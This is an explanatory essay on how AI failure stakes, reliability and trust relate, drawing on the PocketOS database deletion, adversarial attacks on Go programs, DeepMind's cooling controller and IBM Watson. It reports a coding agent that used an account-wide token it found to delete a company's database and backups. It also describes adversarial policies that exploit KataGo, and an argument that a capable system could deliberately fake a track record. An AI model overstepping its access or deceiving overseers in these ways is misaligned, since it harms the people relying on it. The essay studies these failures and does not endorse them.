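# Whether AI failures stay low-stakes, and how trust in AI grows with capability

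## What makes a failure low-stakes, and what does it mean to trust a system?

A game-playing program that makes a bad move loses a board game, but a program with access to a company's servers can lose the company's data by running the wrong command.

Both are failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and would count equally in a tally of errors. They differ in their stakes, meaning how much someone stands to lose if the system fails at the task, including whether they can undo the loss. People once mostly watched such programs play. They now take medical and legal advice from newer systems, ride in cars that these systems drive, and let them operate company systems, so how much people lose when a system fails now matters at least as much as how often it fails.

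Capability is what a system can do, at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs, and how bad its failures are. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, study agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. They point out that an agent that fails on the same tasks every time can have the same score as one that fails at random. Suppose each fails one task in ten. If the first fails only on refunds in foreign currency, its owner can send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest, but the owner of the second has to check everything.

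*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts a definition from older branches of engineering, in which a reliable system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Calling a system reliable therefore means nothing until someone has specified what counts as a failure. Besides wrong results, Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, even if the agent completes the task. In their view, a system that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human has done its job.

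### Stakes belong to the task and its surroundings

The same AI error can be harmless or serious, depending on who relies on it, whether anyone checks it and whether the loss is reversible. Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same wrong deadline for a court appeal. A student who asked out of curiosity loses nothing. A paralegal who checks the date on the court's website loses a minute. A claimant who relies on the answer and files late may lose the case, and correcting the answer afterwards won't restore it.

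A real case from April 2026 shows the same thing with the error held fixed. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the founder's account that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms then could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

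Railway offered two ways to make that deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog, that a customer who deleted a storage volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. The agent had found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine, and it used the programming interface. An action that would have been recoverable from the dashboard therefore became a threat to the business. Railway later added the 48-hour window to the programming interface too, which lowered the stakes without any change to the agent. Abdelwahab works for Railway, so he has a motive to dwell on the agent's behaviour, and he does. But the detail about the two routes reflects badly on his employer's product, which makes it easier to believe.

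The case also shows the difference between stakes and severity, which is the size of the harm from one failure, given that it happens. The company had its whole database at stake, but the severity was much lower because Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, puts the disruption at 30 hours. That is still serious for a firm whose customers have people waiting at the counter.

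European law uses the same idea. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), and its duties grow with the risk of the application. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists computer games, spam filters and customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risk. Sorting by type of product is a sensible start, but it is coarse. The harm from a customer service chatbot's mistake depends on what the customer does next, whereas a bad move in a computer game only loses the game.

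### Expected loss, and what an average hides

A simple formula puts frequency and cost together:

expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × average severity

Suppose a company gives a system 100 small tasks. The system fails on 10% of them, and each failure costs $10, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.10 × $10 = $100. A better system fails on only 1% of tasks, so the company trusts it with 1,000 more important tasks, where each failure costs $1,000. The expected loss is now 1,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $10,000.

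The system became ten times less likely to fail, but the company's expected loss rose a hundredfold, from $100 to $10,000. The company also used the system ten times as much, so it should still expect ten failures, and each one now loses a hundred times as much money. To keep the expected loss at $100 on the new work, the failure rate would have to drop to one in 10,000, which is a thousand times lower than where it started. The new arrangement may still be worthwhile if the higher-stakes tasks earn enough, but the company can't tell from a falling failure rate alone whether it is losing less.

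The first term of the formula is hard to estimate in practice. Newspapers report incidents, but hardly anyone records how many times people used the system without one. Pan and colleagues therefore decline to turn incident reports into rates, because without a count of uses, the reported failures could come from an unreliable system or a widely used one.

The third term, the average cost per failure, can hide a worse problem, which is a rare but very large loss. Suppose the failure rate is still 1% and the average cost is still $1,000, but 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $1 and the remaining one costs $999,001. The expected loss over 1,000 tasks is still $10,000, but a company that runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of having the large failure. The other 99% of companies will each see around ten failures, lose around $10 and conclude from accurate records that their expected loss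 is a thousandth of what it really is. The unlucky 1% will lose about a million dollars, and a small firm may not survive long enough for later tasks to bring its average loss down.

Large losses can also occur together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail at the same time. The expected loss is the same whether a hundred companies suffer the same error on one morning or over ten years, but the companies are in a different position in each case.

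Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the formula for a single task, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which they take from Kaplan and Garrick's classic 1981 treatment of risk. They don't average the result into their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average score. Older safety-critical industries set a separate limit on the worst class of failure. Rabanser and colleagues note, for example, that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

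### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), defines "low-stakes" more strictly, in a way that rules out rare ruinous failures. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

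Christiano wanted to split a hard problem into parts. Much of the worry about AI systems concerns distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. A system may behave badly when it meets unfamiliar inputs. In a low-stakes setting this is tolerable, because people can record the mistakes and correct them by training on the new data while the total harm is still small. That leaves the problem of choosing a good objective to train on. Christiano puts everything else into a second part, which he calls "handling catastrophes" and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate.

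Formally, let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that the system decides well afterward. Let k be the delay before training catches up, counted in decisions. Then ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. Christiano asks that the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that always decides as people would want, grow no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted total shortfall is only ten times as large, so the permitted shortfall per decision falls to a tenth.

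The argument that a real system would meet that target relies on ρ already assuming good decisions afterwards. This makes the total shortfall a sum of single-step shortfalls, and ordinary training reduces each of those. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form for simple models, whose training problem has a single minimum. Neural networks lack this property, and Christiano offers only a plausibility argument for them, though he says the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

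The low-stakes assumption is about the environment a system works in, not how good the system is. PocketOS's database is an example. One decision made through the programming interface could destroy the company's records, so ρ was enormous and no amount of later training would have helped. With a 48-hour window to undo it, the same decision matters little if somebody notices in time.

That proviso is the weakest part of the idea. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true value of many decisions when they are made, since it may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He also denies that low-stakes means safe. Even in a society whose safeguards force any large change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, he writes, things can still go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, because no single step would have seemed worth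 stopping.

### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do a task well when the person cannot fully check its work. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, whatever the person believes about it. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and found that other writers had defined trust as a belief, an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable and a kind of behaviour. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, which influences what people do but does not determine it.

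People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because she doesn't have time to switch it on. An overworked clerk may pass along a chatbot's answers even though he half suspects they are wrong. So a rise in the use of AI systems is not by itself evidence that people trust them more, and people who express doubts about AI in a survey may still rely on it.

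Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, which is also harmful but rarely makes the news. For example, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

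Lee and See add two subtler ways trust can go wrong. Trust has poor resolution when people trust a much better system only slightly more than a worse one. It has low specificity when people trust a system as a whole instead of judging each function separately. Low specificity seems especially likely with a chatbot, because people use the same text box to ask for a recipe and a drug dose.

Lee and See's scheme needs one adjustment for AI agents. They compare trust with the automation's "capability", which they treat as the same thing as its trustworthiness. The two may be close enough for an autopilot, but not for AI agents, since Rabanser and colleagues stress that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits. Someone who matches trust to benchmark scores may therefore overtrust the system.

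Even someone whose trust in a system is perfectly calibrated needs to know the stakes to decide when to rely on it unchecked. Suppose that checking the earlier invented system, which fails 1% of the time, costs $1 per task and catches every failure. If a failure costs $10, the expected loss without checking is 10 cents per task, so checking wastes money. If a failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10 per task, so checking saves $9. Someone who rightly stops checking low-stakes tasks can therefore be wrong to carry the habit over to high-stakes ones, even if their estimate of the system's reliability hasn't changed.

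Whether AI failures stay low-stakes depends on whether failure rates fall fast enough to offset wider use and more harmful mistakes, and whether very large losses stay rare. Better benchmark scores don't establish either, and in the first attempts to measure reliability separately, it has improved much more slowly than those scores. Trust may not follow reliability, because people and institutions may respond instead to something easier to see, such as fluent answers or a long run of successes on small tasks. Such a run may be weak evidence of reliability on large tasks, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a sufficiently capable system could produce one deliberately.

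## How do game-playing programs fail, and what were their successors trusted to do?

Board games give unusually clear evidence about how a very capable system fails. The rules determine who won, strong players can often identify the move that lost the game, and a loss harms nobody. Much of the best evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

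### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network, which learned from 30 million positions in human games, estimated how likely an expert would be to play each legal move. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

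A tree search combined the two. Starting from the current position, it followed one line of play after another, and at each step it picked the move with the highest score:

score = average result of the move so far + a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore began with moves an expert might play and turned to others as the bonus for the first ones shrank. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game simulated to the end. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

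This design saves a great deal of computation, but it can fail in two ways. A move with a probability of 0.0003 starts with a bonus a thousand times smaller than a move with a probability of 0.3, so the search may barely explore it even if it is the best move. The value network can also misevaluate a position unlike those it was trained on, and the search corrects the error only if it goes deep enough.

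### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games of five, which decided the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, he was struggling until move 78, when he placed a stone in the middle of the board that stunned many experts, according to AFP's *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016). AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained that the value network still put AlphaGo's chances at around 70% at that point, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87 (NPR, 2016). By then, AlphaGo had made four moves based on a badly wrong estimate. It never recovered, and resigned after 180 moves.

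David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said that because the program improves by playing itself, it is "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". beSUCCESS, a news site that covered the press conference, also quotes him as saying that DeepMind could not easily find such weaknesses through internal tests alone. The programmers weren't good enough at Go to probe AlphaGo themselves, so they needed someone like Lee. Hassabis called the defeat valuable for that reason, and it was one game in a match AlphaGo had already won.

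Three months later Aja Huang, another of AlphaGo's developers, said in a talk at Leiden University that the problem was gone. In wineandgolover's (2016) forum thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, another user posted notes from the recording. Huang's slide suggested that the right answer might have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or that the value network might have seen too few similar positions in training. The latest version answered move 78 correctly, apparently after more training of the same kind. Someone in the audience asked how many more such weaknesses the network had, but the notes don't include an answer.

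This was close to what Christiano means by a low-stakes setting, where developers can wait for a mistake and then train on it. But DeepMind could check the repair only on the position Lee had found, and AlphaGo's correct play there was little evidence of how it would play in positions nobody had tried.

### Training an opponent to find the holes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built a program to search for ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself and combines policy and value networks with a tree search, much as AlphaGo did. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo, the "victim", so that it could not learn during the attack, and trained their program, the "adversary", only to beat that copy.

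The adversary started from random settings and at first lost to any competent opponent, so the researchers gave it a series of increasingly strong opponents. The first was an early, weak version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched it to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search more deeply. The adversary's only advantage was that it could query KataGo's network. An ordinary Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would play as it would itself, but the adversary looked up what KataGo's network would play and planned around that.

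The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only when KataGo did little or no search. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo.

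The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, loosely at first, while keeping enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few ordinary defensive moves, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chances stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate had also been too high in game 4, though never above 99%.

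KataGo's strength depends partly on how much it searches, measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, but even the low end would be remarkable for an opponent this weak. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

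The adversary is very weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. On a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. As in rock-paper-scissors, KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If the adversary had won by playing better Go, the experiment would only have shown that KataGo could be stronger.

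People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server. He also won after giving that program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

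More search helps up to a point. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, the researchers raised the search to 500,000, and it found a winning move in eight of them. But when they gave it a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move every time.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such a ring. That was enough to beat the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version searching only 32 visits a move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games at 4,096 visits a move.

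In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more determined effort to defend Go programs would succeed. They wanted a program that didn't make losing blunders a human would avoid, and that couldn't be beaten reliably by an adversary trained with little compute. None of the three defences met that standard.

The first defence was the developer's own method, training on hand-picked ring positions, which by then had run for much longer. The original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo was 0%, but further training brought the rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

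They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a sequence that relies on taking one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, KataGo's developer writes that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when he changes the rule. His best guess is that the network never learned the one shape in which the rule decides the game, because the rule so rarely matters.

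Their second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, trained against the final KataGo, still beat it 90% of the time with 26% of its computing power, and won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The arms race therefore gave KataGo some protection, mainly against attacks that used less computing power.

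For the third, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small overlapping patches of the board. Its developer had suspected that such a network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, while the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5%.

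The most likely remaining cause is the training. The developer explains that large rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it sees too few to learn them well, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over. Rings also come in an enormous number of variants. A human who understands the idea can handle them all in much the same way, while KataGo seems to need training on each. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing, and in their arms race, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

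In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) still conclude that none of the defences withstands an adversary that adapts to it. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their exact win rates may not hold for later networks.

The best-known result since then came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a handicap of two free stones, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his starting lead of about 18 points, according to quotes in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. That is nearly the opposite of a ring attack, which needs a large and complicated fight. Shin doubted that he could win consistently on the same terms, and he had said before the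 match that humans cannot beat AI in an even game. His victory is evidence of how large KataGo's lead is in normal play, but it has little bearing on whether the holes remain.

### A failure rate that depends on the opponent

These experiments show the difference between a system's average-case performance, on typical inputs, and its worst-case performance, on the inputs hardest for it. KataGo's average play was far beyond any human's, but its worst-case play was poor enough for a beginner-level program to exploit. Years of progress on average play had not fixed the worst case.

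The expected-loss formula uses a single failure rate, but KataGo's failure rate depends on its opponent. Against nearly everyone who plays it normally, KataGo has almost no chance of losing a large ring through neglect, but it loses 97% of its games against the adversary. A company that relied on such a system would need to know which kind of opponent it would face. KataGo's record in use would not have revealed the 97% rate. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

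Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result may not carry over to other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, since the programs are far above human level, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the whole game consists of resisting an opponent. Their argument is good evidence against the hope that capability alone brings robustness, because one clear counterexample is enough. It is weaker evidence that any other particular system has a weakness as large as KataGo's.

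Finding the ring attack took a deliberate search, with thousands of days of processor time and access to a copy of the victim. In fraud detection or computer security, people have a reason to make that effort. In many other jobs nobody does, so a weakness matters only if ordinary events happen to expose it. That can happen, as when Lee found a weakness through skill alone, though he was also an opponent trying to win.

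### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind's next well-known application was cooling Google's data centres, a job with no opponent. In July 2016, four months after the match with Lee, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced that neural networks were helping to run the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that keep Google's servers from overheating. The stakes were higher than in a board game because Google's search and email run on those servers, but a cooling plant changes slowly enough for people to notice many mistakes in time.

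The networks learned from records that thousands of sensors had already collected. One set predicted how much energy the building would use beyond what its computers needed. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check a proposed setting against the plant's operating limits before recommending it. At this stage the system only gave advice, the role IBM also chose for its quiz-winning program Watson in cancer care. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Evans and Gao report that in a test on a live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40% when the operators followed the recommendations and rose again when they stopped.

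Two years later the system was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) say in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the idea came from the operators, who had learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Their experience was a reason to want automation, but not evidence that the system was ready for it.

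DeepMind added eight safeguards to the new arrangement. Every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions. It checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and a separate control system at the data centre then checks it against its own limits. If the AI still breaks a safety limit, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can return to the old rules at any time.

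The Go results suggest that some of these safeguards deserve more trust than others. A filter that removes low-confidence actions would not have helped KataGo, whose confidence was above 99% while it was losing. The cooling system has no adversary, but it chooses among billions of possible actions, and always picking the one with the best forecast tends to favour actions whose forecasts are too optimistic. The operators' limits and the local check don't depend on the network's confidence, so they can still block a bad action that the network is confident about, provided that somebody thought to set the relevant limit.

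As a safeguard, DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. Over the first nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% to around 30%, and DeepMind planned to widen the range as the technology matured. (The 40% from 2016 came from a different measure, so the two figures don't show a decline.) But these are the company's own performance figures. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable without saying how often it fell back to the neutral state or how often an operator took over, which an outsider would need to know to judge its reliability.

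The cooling system was also a different system from AlphaGo, and it may not have learned in the same way. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, since the controller may instead have predicted the results of actions and chosen among them. Success at Go may have made people at Google more willing to listen to DeepMind, but it was little evidence that this system would keep servers cool. The advisory stage did provide such evidence, because operators could compare the system's proposals with their own judgement before any were carried out.

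When DeepMind and Google took the work to buildings run by others, they began with experiments again. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes live trials at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. This time the controller did use reinforcement learning. It saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other, and according to the survey it kept the buildings comfortable about as reliably as Trane's existing controls. Commercial buildings are harder to manage in some ways because demand for cooling changes as people come and go, so even a good record in data centres would not have shown how well the system would cope there.

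## What happened when a quiz-winning program was sent to advise on cancer?

DeepMind could judge its cooling system by reading an electricity meter, but IBM used its program Watson for work that is much harder to evaluate. In February 2011, Watson beat the two most successful players of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. Two years later, a leading cancer hospital was presenting it as ready to advise doctors on treatment.

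### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, the first of three contestants to buzz in after the host reads a clue may answer it. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, a wrong one subtracts it, and staying silent loses nothing. Good players therefore need to know how likely they are to be right, and IBM's researchers designed Watson to estimate this.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson answered a clue. It first identified the kind of answer required, such as a city or a president. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for candidate answers. This produced several hundred, which a quick filter cut to about a hundred. Watson looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. Some counted shared words, and others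 compared dates, places or grammar. One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Given a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date, counting shared words produces similar scores for both men. The program that analysed grammar scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon.

A statistical model then combined the scores into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that a candidate was right. The model had learned how to weigh the scorers from old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was high enough, given the state of the game.

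Good confidence estimates can improve accuracy as much as extra knowledge. Suppose two programs can each answer 40 out of 100 clues correctly. One has confidence estimates that perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so if it answers only its best 50, it gets 40 of them right, or 80%. The other's estimates are no better than chance, so it gets only 40% right however few it answers. By 2010, Watson was attempting about 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right in tests on new clues.

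### Why it answered "Toronto"

Each game has one round, called Final Jeopardy, in which contestants must answer. In Watson's first game against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the category for that round was "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and a smaller one named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, while Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

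The question marks signalled low confidence. In *Smartest Machine*, a question-and-answer page, project leader David Ferrucci (2011) put Watson's confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, its second choice. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at that confidence. Answering a $1,000 clue at 14% confidence would lose $720 on average (0.86 × $1,000 − 0.14 × $1,000), so it is better not to answer.

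A person would have ruled out Toronto at once because it is in Canada. But Watson had learned from past games that a category's title is a poor guide to the type of answer. Ferrucci lists old clues from the category "U.S. Cities" whose answers were shuffleboard, the Erie Canal and the Emerald City. Watson therefore gave the title little weight, and it found more wartime evidence for Toronto, whose main airport is named after Lester Pearson. When the clue itself began with "This U.S. City", Watson put Chicago first. Giving category titles little weight was sound on average but wrong here. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) quotes a blunter explanation from Ferrucci: "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there."

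Watson lost $947 of its $36,681 on the mistake. Contestants bet after seeing only the category, so the size of the bet did not depend on Watson's confidence in Toronto. *Watson’s wagering strategies* (Tesauro, 2011) explains that Watson predicted its accuracy from the category title, using its results on thousands of old categories, and then looked for the bet that gave it the best chance of winning the match without too much risk. It bet little because it was far ahead with another whole game to play. Rashid (2011), in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, gives Watson's confidence as about 30%, which may be this earlier estimate rather than its confidence in Toronto.

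The rules also capped the loss, since no contestant could bet more than their score. Watson earned $41,413 in the second game alone, more than the $24,000 that Jennings, the runner-up, earned over both. If everyone had played the second game the same way, Watson would have won the match even after losing its entire score on Toronto. The mistake did so little damage that an IBM engineer wore a Toronto Blue Jays jacket to the next recording, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

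Watson's caution was partly a human decision. In practice games, it began to bet huge amounts on Daily Doubles, clues on which only one player bets and answers, because that strategy won most often over many games. Ferrucci disliked how much it could lose in any one game, so he had the team change the strategy. He was guarding against the kind of rare, large loss that a company can miss when it looks at an average.

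Unlike KataGo, which was confident while it was losing, Watson had low confidence in its wrong answer. On most clues, it could therefore have avoided such an error by not answering.

### From the studio to the hospital

During the broadcast of the match, IBM staff suggested that Watson could help doctors diagnose difficult cases, IEEE Spectrum reported. The company planned to announce a medical assistant, developed with two universities, the day after the last episode.

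In The New York Times, Markoff credited Watson with a "facility with medical diagnosis" because it had answered "narcolepsy" to a clue about a disorder that can make people nod off while standing up. But Watson only had to name a disorder that the clue described, whereas a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a patient's account and tests, and then decide what to do about it.

Watson's speed on the buzzer also helped it win, as IBM's researchers acknowledged. When its confidence in an answer was high, it could press the buzzer in as little as 10 milliseconds, and in the second round of the first game it beat the champions to 24 of 30 clues. That speed contributed to the victory that made Watson famous, but it was no use for advising on cancer.

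IBM then worked with two large cancer hospitals on separate products, which are easy to confuse.

The first was the Oncology Expert Advisor at the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. It was supposed to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital shelved it in late 2016. Auditors later found it had cost $62.1 million and that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules, The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports.

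According to a Forbes article quoted by Best Practice AI, the project's focus moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned trials at two other hospitals never happened. MD Anderson also changed its medical-records software, but nobody updated the Advisor to match, so it could not use current patient data (Open Minds, *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*). Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, blames poor leadership, and these details support him. The auditors were reviewing procurement, so their findings are poor evidence of the quality of the Advisor's medical advice. They do show that a failed AI project can cost a hospital a lot of money even if no patient gets the wrong treatment.

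The second product was Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It took a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". Unlike the Advisor, it reached many hospitals. In 2018 IBM said it covered 13 types of cancer and was used in 230 hospitals, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) puts the number of patients at more than 84,000.

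### What the internal documents described

In July 2018, the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The documents were slides that a senior health officer at IBM had presented in the summer of 2017. They reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" found by IBM's medical specialists and customers. In one example, a patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe or fatal bleeding.

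KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that the slides attributed the problem mostly to Watson's training. IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained it on a small number of invented patients, called "synthetic" cases. The treatments Watson learned to recommend for them came from a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. A hospital elsewhere that bought the system may therefore have been getting the habits of a few New York doctors, when it expected conclusions from a large body of patient data.

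Morris (2018) reported in Fortune that IBM called this "not an accurate or timely representation" and maintained that the recommendations were based on data from real patients. That conflicts with the slides' account of the training, which is more believable because an IBM executive speaking to colleagues had little reason to invent faults in the company's product. The slides were a year old by then, though, so IBM may have fixed some of the errors.

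The 84,000 patients don't settle the matter either, because IBM gave no count of the failures among them.

Morris also reported that no patient had been harmed. But a doctor at a hospital in Jupiter, Florida, insulted the product to IBM's executives and told them, "We bought it for marketing", according to The Daily Beast. The hospital had also hoped that IBM would eventually deliver what it had promised. If other hospitals bought Watson for similar reasons, the number of customers reflected its fame more than its medical value.

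### Did Watson agree with doctors?

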